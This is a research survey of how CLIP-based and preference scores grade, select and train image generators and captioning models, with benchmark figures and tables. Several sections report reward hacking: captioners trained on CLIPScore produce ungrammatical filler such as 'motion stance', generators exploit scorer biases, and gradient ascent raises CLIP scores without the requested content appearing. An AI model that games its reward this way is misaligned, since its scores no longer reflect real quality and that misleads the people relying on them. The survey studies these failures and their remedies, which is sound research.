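These accuracy figures are only as reliable as the benchmark's graders. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the grading in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, grades colour, shape and texture, and an object detector called UniDet grades position. The grade for complex prompts is a weighted average that includes CLIPScore itself.

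BLIP-VQA scores agree only weakly with human ratings. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of how well images match their prompts. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, times 100) was 23.0 for BLIP-VQA and 11.8 for CLIPScore. VQAScore, a multimodal model's probability of answering "yes", did best at 39.8. The gains in colour and texture are therefore less certain than their two-decimal precision implies.

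The result for position also varied between studies. Ma and colleagues generated 64 pictures per prompt with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. Selecting among them by CLIPScore raised the position grade from 0.243 to 0.299, and selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.315. CLIPScore may have helped because a detector can confirm an arrangement only if it finds both objects. CLIPScore responds to missing objects, so selecting by it should yield more pictures that contain both, and some of those will have the right arrangement by chance. The size of this effect would depend on how often the generator leaves out an object. Neither study reports how often both objects were present, so this explanation is untested.

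Some of the change in position grades may be noise. The aesthetic score contains no information about the requested arrangement, yet selecting by it raised the position grade from 0.243 to 0.259 with FLUX and lowered it from 0.26 to 0.23 with Infinity. Selecting by CLIPScore raised the grade with FLUX by more than either of these changes, so CLIPScore's flat result with Infinity does not hold for every generator.

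Human ratings don't rely on the graders. *GenAI-Bench* used 800 prompts written by professional designers and collected nine pictures per prompt from each of two generators, DALL-E 3 and SD-XL. Three people rated every picture from 1 to 5 for how well it fit the prompt. "Advanced" prompts involve counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning. The last row shows the best possible result, which comes from always choosing the picture that people rated highest.

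| Picture chosen from nine by | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | SD-XL, basic | SD-XL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.51 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 3.02 |
| CLIPScore | 4.53 | 3.73 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| HPS v2 | 4.60 | 3.78 | 3.99 | 3.15 |
| PickScore | 4.60 | 3.81 | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| VQAScore | 4.62 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 3.29 |
| People's own ratings | 4.89 | 4.46 | 4.41 | 3.70 |

On advanced prompts, the best available image was almost 0.7 points better than a random one. Selecting by CLIPScore gained 0.04 points over random choice with SD-XL and lost 0.04 with DALL-E 3, as would be expected from a score that barely distinguishes the images. HPS v2 and PickScore gained between 0.01 and 0.15, so fine-tuning CLIP on human choices did little to fix its weakness on these prompts. VQAScore achieved about 40% of the possible gain.

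CLIPScore helped more with basic prompts, and more with SD-XL than with DALL-E 3. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) found larger benefits with two older versions of Stable Diffusion. Across two sets of prompts, choosing images by CLIP rather than at random raised their human-rated quality by 6 to 19 points, for example from 59.0 to 78.0 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on DrawBench. Two scores from models that judge the match between image and text more closely did better than CLIP in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Older generators probably make more of the gross errors that CLIP can detect, such as leaving out an object. CLIPScore is less useful for choosing images when a generator seldom makes those errors.

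### Bias, diversity and the limits of selection

Ma and colleagues use the term *verifier hacking* for search that overfits to a scorer's bias. They saw it most clearly with a generator that makes pictures of ImageNet's object classes. They used CLIP as a classifier and kept the pictures with the highest score for each class. Another classifier could recognise the chosen pictures more easily, but the pictures also became more alike as the amount of search increased. CLIP scores each picture separately, so the score doesn't reward variety across the set, and the most typical view of a class can score highest every time.

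Two slower search methods reduced this loss. One repeatedly tried small changes to a starting noise, and the other tried alternatives partway through denoising. Both stayed close to their starting points, so different starts still led to different pictures. On DrawBench, they raised the chosen score slightly less than simple selection did.

When Ma and colleagues used CLIPScore to choose among FLUX's pictures for DrawBench, the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.68, but the average grade from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal judge, rose from 84.3 to 86.2 out of 100. The grade covered accuracy, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect. Choosing by the average rank under CLIPScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score raised the grade to 88.2.

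Choosing images by score can do only limited damage, because every candidate comes from the unchanged generator. If a flaw appears in a fraction q of the generator's pictures, the chance that at least one of N candidates has it is at most N × q, so the chance that the chosen image has it is also at most N × q. With 195 candidates, a flaw that occurs once in a million pictures can occur in at most about one in 5,000 chosen images, however much it raises the score. Training the generator's weights removes this limit, because each update can make a rewarded flaw more common.

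### Raising the score by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent has no such protection, since it does not wait for a high-scoring picture to turn up. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, demonstrated this in two ways. They first took an ordinary picture and looked for a small change δ that raises its score with a text T:

maximise s(T, I + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

One method computes whether each pixel value should go up or down to raise CLIP's cosine similarity score, then moves every value a small, limited amount in that direction. Each change adds very little to the score, but a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so the effects add up. The resulting image looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher. Random sampling would practically never produce this pattern, because tens of thousands of tiny changes must all be in the right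 direction.

The second demonstration adjusted only the input of BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture in one pass, rather than the pixels themselves. The search started from a picture of a dog and maximised the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with only slight changes in colour. Restricting the search to pictures that a generator can make was therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. Both demonstrations are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

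Their remedy is to average the score over randomly altered copies of the picture:

s_Aug(T, I) = average of s(T, I′) over random alterations I′ of I

The alterations change the colours, shift or resize the picture, or cut out a piece. A pattern of pixels that raises the score for one exact picture usually stops working after such a change, but a cat is still recognisable. Maximising the averaged score, starting from the same picture of a dog, soon produced a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose about as much as before, so it did not distinguish the real change from the spurious one.

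Liu and colleagues also generated pictures for 30,000 COCO captions and tested whether CLIP and a separate retrieval model could each pick the right caption for a picture from 100 candidates.

| Pictures | Right caption according to CLIP | Right caption according to the separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, an earlier method that maximises CLIP's score | 91.9% | 28.8% |
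| FuseDream, best version by CLIP | 98.5% | 66.1% |

BigSleep's pictures matched their captions better than real photographs did according to CLIP, but far worse according to a separate model. FuseDream nearly closed that gap, though averaging CLIP scores was not the only difference, since it also chose its starting points from 10,000 candidates and combined several of them. The separate model may also handle BigSleep's odd-looking pictures badly, which would exaggerate the contrast.

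Averaging the score over altered copies of an image does not fix its weaknesses with grammar. If an image swaps the colours of two objects, shifting or resizing it does not correct the swap. Maximising the averaged score for "a dog near a boat" produced a boat with a dog-like sail, though this was partly because BigGAN's training pictures rarely combine such objects. Liu and colleagues then built scenes by pasting one generated picture onto another. For an elephant on a roof, a version with a clear break around the pasted part scored about the same as a seamless one, so they needed a second objective to remove the break.

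### Sunglasses that never appear

Newer tools have not removed the problem. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) edits a picture by training a small network for that one edit, while the large image generator and the score stay fixed. The small network learns how to change the picture from the gradient of the score. When the request was to add sunglasses, this raised CLIP's cosine from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues then replaced the score with a signal from the image generator, based on how its predictions differ between a description of the original and one of the desired result. This produced visible sunglasses with a cosine of only 0.271.

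With the 2.5 multiplier from the original CLIPScore, the failed edit scores 0.89 and the successful one 0.68, so the score ranks the pair in the wrong order by a large margin. No benchmark of ready-made pictures would contain this pair, since the failed picture exists only because a program searched for a high score.

One example cannot show how common such failures are. Zhou and colleagues also ran 300 face edits with CLIP similarity as the target and compared their method with six others. Their method reached the highest cosine similarity, 0.354, against 0.265 for the next best. It was among the weakest on HPS v2 but had the best ImageReward score, −0.60 against −0.74 for the runner-up, so many of the high CLIP scores may reflect real edits. However, nobody counted how often the requested change was visible.

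### Adjusting the starting noise

A less risky use of gradients changes only the random noise from which a generator starts. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, did this with generators that need a single denoising step, which makes the gradient cheap and stable. They took at most 50 steps, limited the size of each update, and added a term that keeps the noise typical of what the generator met in training:

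K(ε) = (d − 1) ln ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

In this formula, ε is the noise vector, ‖ε‖ is its length and d is the number of values in it. The term is largest when the length is √(d − 1), which is very close to the length of almost every random noise vector with d values. The term does not restrict the vector's direction, so it makes strange inputs less likely but still possible.

Optimising for CLIPScore alone raised SD-Turbo's benchmark scores from 0.55 to 0.66 for colour, from 0.44 to 0.55 for shape and from 0.57 to 0.66 for texture. The aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.48, as it also did with selection from Infinity and FLUX. HPS v2 and PickScore improved accuracy by a similar amount or less, but raised the aesthetic score. Combining these three rewards with ImageReward gave 0.78 for colour, 0.62 for shape and 0.75 for texture, with an aesthetic score of 5.70.

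A smaller test by Eyring and colleagues, with 50 prompts per property, shows that a higher CLIP score can come with lower accuracy. Optimising CLIP alone raised its score from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimising all four rewards raised it only to 0.437. But the images from the combined reward scored higher on BLIP-VQA, with 82.1% against 70.1% for colour and 77.4% against 66.9% for shape.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, tested the combined method with human raters on 200 prompts. SD-Turbo's average rating rose from 0.46 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement appeared in human ratings as well as automatic scores. The gain was much larger for position (0.48 to 0.66) than for complex prompts (0.46 to 0.48).

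Kasaei and colleagues also compared twelve automatic scores with human ratings, and CLIPScore was not among the best for any kind of prompt. They therefore built their reward from HPS, ImageReward and two scores based on answering questions about the picture, leaving out CLIPScore and PickScore. With this reward the human rating reached 0.67, and choosing the best result from five starting noises raised it to 0.75. When they used ImageReward alone, however, both selection and gradient ascent still produced some pictures with requested objects missing, and neither got the relation between a giraffe and an aeroplane right.

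## Captioning models trained with CLIP rewards

Training a captioning model on a score, unlike selecting captions by it, can make a once-rare wording the model's usual one. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues trained captioning models on CLIPScore, and the captions became more detailed but ungrammatical.

### A captioner trained on CLIPScore

Cho and colleagues trained a captioning model on COCO. CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder turns a photograph into features, and a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers writes the caption. The model learned to predict the human captions word by word for the first 15 passes through the data, then policy-gradient updates raised a reward for another 25. All 40 passes took less than a day on eight graphics cards.

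The table compares the rewards. In the retrieval test, CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks the 5,000 test photographs by similarity to each caption. The last column gives the share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first.

| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right photograph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions, for comparison | – | – | 29.5% |
| Imitation of human captions only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
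| CIDEr as reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore as reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore together | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and a grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

With CLIPScore as the only reward, retrieval performance almost doubled and overtook that of the human captions. The human captions are a weaker baseline for retrieval than they might seem, because COCO annotators mostly described the main objects and weren't trying to distinguish one photograph from thousands of others. CIDEr, which measures overlap with the human captions, fell by 90%.

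Many of the captions begin sensibly and then become incoherent. One about cyclists ends with "outside a red brick building motion stance p", and one about an airport with "terminal window motion position area motionn". Another has a zebra standing near a brick wall "area area with grey stance position stance". Some captions break off mid-word, probably because the model kept writing until it reached its length limit.

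Words such as "area", "position" and "stance" fit almost any photograph of an animal or a person, so they may slightly raise the cosine similarity whatever the picture shows. Cho and colleagues did not test this by removing these endings and scoring the captions again.

### Added detail and added words

Cho and colleagues attribute the low CIDEr partly to details that are missing from the human captions. For the photograph of the cyclists, for example, the unrepaired model's caption includes a blue advertisement, and the caption from the version with the grammar score includes a "blue sign", which is in none of the five human captions.

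To measure such details, they built FineCapEval, a set of 1,000 photographs, half from COCO and half from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images. Five people described each photograph in a detailed sentence and listed phrases for its background, its objects and the relations between them. The first column of results below gives the CIDEr score against the detailed sentences. The others give the average percentage of the words in those phrases that also occur in the model's caption.

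| Training | CIDEr, detailed captions | Background words | Object words | Relation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr as reward | 12.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIPScore as reward | 13.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CLIPScore and a grammar score | 19.3 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

Missing details in the COCO captions do not seem to be the main reason for the low CIDEr, because the model trained on CLIPScore alone also did poorly against detailed captions. It scored 13.9, hardly more than the imitation model's 13.5. Only the version with the grammar score did clearly better.

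The word percentages rose, but long captions tend to score higher on this measure because a caption gets credit for every matching word and loses nothing for extra, repeated or misplaced ones. The published code also looks for a word's letters anywhere in the caption, so it would find "on" in any caption that ends with "motion". The rise in background words, from 11.6% to 20.8%, is probably too large for this scoring to explain entirely. For objects, the CIDEr model is a safer baseline than the imitation model, whose 13.0% is oddly low, and the gain over the CIDEr model is only about three points.

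Retrieval gives better evidence of real detail. If an ending raises a caption's score equally with every photograph, the ranking of the photographs does not change, so the gain in retrieval must come from words that fit some photographs better than others. But CLIP produced both the ranking and the reward, and the result was not checked with a separate retrieval model. A false detail that CLIP associates with the right photograph would therefore count as a success.

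### A reward for grammar

CLIP never learned to produce language, and Cho and colleagues blame this for the broken sentences. Their remedy was a *grammar head*, a small two-layer network that takes CLIP's text vector and estimates the probability that the caption is grammatical. Its positive examples were human captions. For the negative ones, a program damaged human captions in one of five ways:

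- It copied a sequence of up to three words and inserted it elsewhere, up to three times.
- It removed up to three words in a row.
- It inserted up to three random words.
- It replaced up to three words with random ones, an operation that the paper calls swapping.
- It shuffled all the words.

They trained the grammar head and CLIP's text encoder together, using CLIP's usual contrastive loss as well, and left the image encoder unchanged. The new reward was

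R = 2 × CLIPScore + g

where g is the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical. Training on CLIPScore alone had raised the score by 0.10, which would be worth 0.20 here, while a caption that the grammar head rejects can lose up to 1. The comparison is rough because the retrained text encoder gives somewhat different scores, but it suggests why broken wording no longer paid.

CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the correct photograph still ranked first for 35.8% of captions. Relative to the imitation model, the repaired version kept about a third of the plain reward's gain in CLIPScore and two thirds of its gain in retrieval. Much of the extra CLIPScore under the plain reward therefore reflected little improvement in how well captions identified the picture.

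The repaired captions are readable but not always true. Cho and colleagues illustrate the added detail with "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The ground was wet, but according to the human captions the planes were on the tarmac. For a picture of a man cycling beside a train, the model trained on CIDEr produced "a man riding a bike next to a train", while the repaired model produced "a person walking on a bike". The grammar head gives little protection against such mistakes because it has no access to the picture and the errors it was trained on included no fluent sentences written to be false.

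### What people preferred

In the original study, people judged only the repaired version. Ten workers per question compared its captions for 50 photographs with another model's, for a total of 500 judgements per row.

| Question | Repaired model better | Imitation model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0% | 41.8% | 9.2% |
| Background | 52.8% | 35.0% | 12.2% |
| Objects | 52.0% | 36.6% | 11.4% |
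| Attributes | 57.2% | 36.8% | 6.0% |
| Relations | 44.6% | 44.2% | 11.2% |

Cho and colleagues describe this as a strong preference. That is fair for attributes, objects and background, but the overall lead is only 245 votes to 209. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur about once in eleven such tests, even if all the judgements were independent. People judged the models equal on relations, even though the repaired version's captions contained more of the right relation words (27.5% on FineCapEval, up from 19.8%). The repaired version had a larger lead over the model trained on CIDEr, at 51.0% to 30.8% overall and 49.2% to 39.6% on relations.

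Two years later, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) had people judge the unrepaired captions in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*. They showed people pairs of captions for photographs from a sample of 1,000. One caption came from their own model, DiCO, and the other from a competitor. People chose which caption would better help someone who could not see the picture, and which was more correct in grammar and content. A tie counted as half a vote for each.

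Captions from the model trained on CLIPScore alone won 11.2% of the votes for helpfulness and 17.9% for correctness. With the grammar score added to the reward, captions won 41.3% and 36.7%. The detail in the captions trained without the grammar score therefore did not make up for their poor grammar, even when people voted on helpfulness. This is a clear case of reward hacking, because a higher CLIPScore came with captions that were worse according to both people and CIDEr.

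### PAC-S and a reward trained on broken captions

The collapse occurs in more than one captioning model. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer and image features from three versions of CLIP. They also tested PAC-S, the CLIP-based score further trained on selected image-caption pairs, and a new reward called Self-Cap.

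Self-Cap uses a captioner's failures to correct the reward. It first trains captioners on CLIPScore and PAC-S and collects their captions. According to the method section, these rewards also include a comparison with human captions, so the worst outputs may be missing from the collection. Self-Cap then fine-tunes CLIP to match each picture in a batch of N to its own human caption rather than to any of 3N − 1 wrong texts, which are the human captions of the other pictures and two machine-written captions for every picture. The fine-tuned CLIP provides the reward for a new captioner.

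The table shows CIDEr and the average number of repeated words per caption on COCO, for two of the three sets of picture features.

| Training | CIDEr, ViT-B/32 | Repeated words, ViT-B/32 | CIDEr, ViT-L/14 | Repeated words, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 112.4 | 1.47 | 126.6 | 1.40 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.17 | 1.1 | 8.79 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.08 | 51.1 | 4.61 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.63 | 82.7 | 2.22 |

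PAC-S caused about half as many repetitions as CLIPScore, even though it had done worse in the tests on shuffled captions. Resistance to random shuffling is evidently a poor guide to how a score behaves as a reward, because a captioner drifts towards the particular broken wordings that score well rather than shuffling words at random.

In the examples, captions from models trained with PAC-S as the reward still have their own recurring phrases about the background, areas and settings, much like the "motion stance" endings. The caption for one photograph of a dinner table ends with "in the background of a boat setting of wine in the background".

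Self-Cap reduced repetition further, but not to the level before reward training, and no second round tested whether a captioner would learn to exploit new faults in the corrected reward. CIDEr reached 81.4 when the wrong captions were the captioners' own failures, but only 41.2 when they were captions that a program had damaged by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words. Mixing both kinds gave 60.4.

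This seems to contradict the success of the grammar head, which was also trained on artificially damaged captions. On ResNet-50 features, the captioner with the grammar score had 1.54 repeated words per caption and a CIDEr of 71.0, compared with 2.71 and 72.0 for Self-Cap. A possible explanation is that the grammar head adds a separate term to the reward, with a weight large enough to outweigh the gains from bad grammar, while Self-Cap has to express grammar and content in a single cosine. Neither study varied this while keeping the wrong captions the same, so the explanation remains a guess.

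### Low CIDEr without broken language

Good long captions can have a CIDEr near 1, so a score that low doesn't prove that captions are nonsense. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) scored the captions of existing models on COCO. ShareGPT4V, a multimodal model that writes long descriptions, had a CIDEr of 0.0. Captions written by people had 87.6, well below the 146.0 of the captioning model BLIP-2. CIDEr therefore exaggerates the damage whenever a reward makes captions longer. The counts of repeated words and the human votes are better evidence.

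Sarto and colleagues also counted captions that end in a word such as "a", "of" or "and". These are the results with ViT-B/32 features:

| Training | CIDEr | Repeated words | Captions with a broken ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 112.4 | 1.47 | 0.3% |
| CIDEr | 129.6 | 1.32 | 24.7% |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 12.23 | 99.2% |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 | 5.13 | 0.7% |
| CLIPScore with human captions | 92.5 | 2.57 | 0.3% |

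Training on CIDEr also produces broken endings. A typical caption is "Three people sitting on a bench on a", probably because short sequences like "on a" occur in many human captions and earn credit for the match. With ViT-L/14 features, the rates of broken endings are similar, at 32.3% for CIDEr and 34.8% for CLIPScore. Heavy repetition, however, appeared only with the CLIP-based rewards.

PAC-S++ is a newer version of PAC-S. Its training makes small adjustments to all layers of CLIP, using COCO photographs with their captions, images that Stable Diffusion generated from the captions, and captions that BLIP generated for the photographs. All the added pairs are correct, so the training data contains no deliberately broken sentences. Even so, when PAC-S++ was used as the reward, broken endings almost disappeared and repetition fell by more than half. Training on COCO-style captions may be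 enough to make strange wording score lower, though not enough to stop repetition.

The reward in the last row of the table is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's similarity to the closest human caption. It is low if either part is low, so a high image score cannot make up for odd wording. This reward prevented most of the damage and still raised CLIPScore from 0.755 to 0.799. However, it requires human captions for every training picture, which CLIPScore was supposed to make unnecessary.

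### DiCO and the strength of optimisation

DiCO, short for Direct CLIP-based Optimization, keeps the score and changes the training method. For each picture, the captioner writes five captions. The scorer picks the best one, w, and the other four, l₁ to l₄, count as losers. The loss is

−log σ( β log[f(w)/f₀(w)] − β Σ γᵢ log[f(lᵢ)/f₀(lᵢ)] )

where f is the probability that the current model gives a caption, f₀ the probability under the model before reward training, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights γᵢ sum to one and are larger for losers with lower scores. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more probable than it was originally, relative to the losers. Once the winner is well ahead, the loss is nearly flat, so there is little reason to move further from the original model. A larger β keeps the captioner closer to it, and Moratelli,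 Caffagni and colleagues used 0.2.

They compared DiCO with ordinary self-critical training, both with CLIPScore as the reward. A classifier judged whether the captions were grammatical.

| Picture features | Method | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right photograph first | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Self-critical | 0.804 | 3.1 | 36.9% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | DiCO | 0.815 | 78.9 | 37.5% | 96.1% |
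| ViT-B/32 | Self-critical | 0.851 | 1.1 | 43.4% | 3.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | DiCO | 0.825 | 81.7 | 46.3% | 94.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Self-critical | 0.865 | 1.1 | 43.3% | 2.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | DiCO | 0.837 | 82.6 | 46.5% | 95.4% |

With both ViT encoders, self-critical training reached a higher CLIPScore than DiCO but a lower retrieval rate. Its extra few hundredths of CLIPScore therefore came from something that did not help CLIP find the right photograph, which fits the idea that vague endings raise a caption's score with many pictures at once. Captions can be made more distinctive without hacked wording, since DiCO achieved the same retrieval or better with about two repeated words per caption instead of nine to twelve.

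CLIPScore had the same weaknesses in both columns of this experiment, but the extent to which the captioner could exploit them differed. Under self-critical training, CIDEr fell as soon as the reward was switched on. The figures in the table come from a favourable point in training, because the researchers stopped each run where a version of CLIPScore that includes human captions was highest.

However, not every collapse is reward hacking. When the same researchers optimised CLIPScore with PPO, a reinforcement learning method common for language models, CIDEr fell from 126.6 to 2.3, but CLIPScore also fell, from 0.758 to 0.732, as did retrieval performance. Because the run failed to increase its own reward, it doesn't show which captions the reward favours.

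### Larger models and longer captions

Researchers have since used CLIP rewards to train captioners built on large language models. In *VLRM*, Dzabraev, Kunitsyn and Ivanyuta (2024) tuned BLIP-2 with reinforcement learning, using CLIP and BLIP-2's own image-text matching model as rewards. The captions became longer and more comprehensive, and CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph first for 90% of them. As with the smaller models, CLIP was used for both training and evaluation, and a longer caption gives it more details to match to the photograph, even if some of them are false.

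A different way to use CLIP is to reward the retrieval result instead of the raw score. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) shows a frozen CLIP the caption together with the right picture and a set of others. If m(c, i) is the match between caption c and picture i, the reward is essentially

log [ exp m(c, i) / Σⱼ exp m(c, j) ]

where the sum runs over all the pictures. Suppose an ending like "motion stance" raises the match with every picture by the same amount. The numerator and the denominator then grow by the same factor, and the reward stays where it was. Empty phrases of this kind should lose their appeal, at least in so far as they really are neutral between pictures.

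False details can help to single out a picture. A caption that mentions a boat may be easier to match with a harbour photograph than one that does not, even if no boat is visible. Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, report that training on retrieval rewards tends to make captions less faithful to the picture and can lead to hallucination, meaning invented content. They responded with better captions for the first stage of training and a planned order of difficulty for the second. Of the captioning results here, this comes closest to the prediction that a similarity reward would encourage plausible but false details, although it concerns retrieval rewards rather than plain CLIPScore.

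CLIP also processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a caption, so nothing a captioner writes after that point, true or false, can change the reward. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 captions, averaging 150 words, with altered versions for the same pictures. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after the 77th token, and CLIP gave both captions exactly the same score. Across all pairs, the median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

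*Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) still lists CLIP similarity among the rewards for multimodal captioning models. *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes an image-text alignment score in a combined reward meant to reduce invented content. According to *Re³Cap*, captioners trained with reinforcement learning still perform worse than those trained directly on good captions.

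Instead of a similarity score, *CapRL* (2025) uses as its reward the accuracy of a language model that answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. If a question is about the number of dogs, a wrong number in the caption lowers the reward. The reward covers only the content of the questions, but unlike cosine similarity, it can treat "three" and "four" as entirely different answers.

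Replacing CLIP with another judge does not end reward hacking. *CapRL++* (2026) warns that captioners exploit the bias of reward models and multimodal judges toward long or short answers, and *CCCaption* (2026) lists excessive length and severe hallucination among the problems reinforcement learning has caused in captioning. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a multimodal judge finds the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and sorts the errors by type. This makes failures easier to diagnose, but the paper acknowledges that it does not eliminate reward hacking. The judge can be wrong about small objects and may overlook things the reference leaves out.

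### Which weaknesses the captions exploit

Tests on edited captions had suggested that a captioner trained on CLIPScore would name more things and neglect grammar. Both effects appeared across two captioning models and three kinds of image features. Repetition and loose word order are therefore the best documented effects, though most of the evidence comes from one group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia.

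Some repeated words may not raise the CLIP score. A self-critical update reinforces all words of a high-scoring caption equally, so "area area" may become more frequent only because it follows a good description. Deleting the repetitions from finished captions and rescoring them would help separate the two cases, but the studies do not report such a test.

SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relations in a caption with those in human captions, suggests that much of the content survives training on CLIPScore. With ViT-B/32 features, Sarto and colleagues reported that this training lowered SPICE from 20.5 to 20.0, while Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues reported a drop to 18.5. CIDEr fell much further, from 112.4 to 1.1. But SPICE combines objects, properties and relations into one score, so a rise in correctly named objects could hide a fall in correct relations.

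Nobody appears to have measured whether this training makes models miscount, confuse positions or mishandle negation more often in their captions. Cho and colleagues did not, and neither did the three Modena studies. The hallucination tests by Sarto and colleagues evaluated the score used as the new reward, which picked the true caption over one with a wrong word in 90.2% of cases, compared with 87.2% for CLIPScore. The tests did not count errors in the trained model's captions, although the paper's introduction and conclusion connect the new reward with fewer invented details.

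The evidence consists of a handful of examples. Sarto and colleagues describe a captioner trained on PAC-S++ that placed a plane "between" two buildings when it was flying behind them, miscounted partly hidden objects, and sometimes invented background details. They call such errors relatively rare and note that captioning systems in general make them. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the human captions describe a single elephant, "alone in a wooded enclosure", while the model trained on CLIPScore produced "two adult adult and baby elephant". The model trained on CIDEr also described two elephants, so CLIPScore can explain at most the mention of a baby.

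Comparing the same captioner before and after reward training, on photographs where the number and arrangement of objects are known, would show whether these errors become more common. If they do, scoring the same captions with the errors corrected would help to show whether CLIP gives the wrong version a higher score or the errors only appear alongside other words that raise the score. Testing negation requires a captioner that sometimes states that something is absent from a picture.

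## Image generators trained with CLIP-based rewards

Captioning models trained on CLIPScore exploited its tolerance for bad grammar. Image generators fail in other ways: glaring colours, distorted bodies, missing objects, or almost the same picture regardless of the random starting noise. Most published training runs use the preference scores HPS or PickScore. Only a few use plain CLIP as the sole reward, and their results range from large improvements to complete collapse.

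### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B in four separate runs, each with a different reward. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, and ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to classify whether a picture fits its prompt. Each run was to make three passes through the same prompts, about 3,000 steps, and they tracked the pictures with eight scores, including the rewards.

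Training with HPS as the reward raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that they looked unreal, and the objects became less accurate. The plots for this run end at 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

The detector and ORM had the opposite effect. Their scores rose, but the aesthetic and preference scores fell, and the pictures became simple scenes centred on one or two objects. PickScore and two scores from multimodal models showed no consistent rise under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and smaller gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

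In all four runs, the generators produced malformed objects and bodies, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body with the head of a bear. The detector and ORM are not contrastive models, so CLIP's design cannot be the only cause. A detector can recognise a racket with a bent frame, and its score does not penalise the bend.

Results on the 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures may explain why no reward prevented this. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of pairs. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42% and MANIQA, an image-quality score, in 39%, so both scored the defective picture higher more often. ImageReward did best among the existing scores, with 68% when ties count as half.

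Hong and colleagues then built *ArtifactReward*, which asks a multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. With p_yes and p_no for the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

Tuning changes the question but not the model's weights. Starting from a one-line question, a program collected examples that the model got wrong, had a language model propose new wordings, and kept the wordings that best predicted the human labels. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors. Tuning used about 200 labelled pictures. The artifact reward then reached 80% on the 202 pairs, but this figure may be too high because the paper describes no separate test pictures.

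Adding the artifact reward to HPS during training made the pictures more realistic and the colours more balanced. On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o grades pictures, realism rose from 0.452 under HPS alone to 0.576, while the aesthetic grade fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Realism also rose when Hong and colleagues added the artifact reward to the detector and to ORM. Multimodal models did the grading in these tests, so human ratings would be a useful check.

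### Weaker and stronger generators

HPS training raised Janus-Pro-1B's consistency grade on WISE from 0.242 to 0.296, even though it lowered the scores from the detector and ORM. WISE uses prompts that require some knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. The consistency grade measures whether the picture shows what the prompt implies. In their supplement, Hong and colleagues report that the grade fell for the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

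| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
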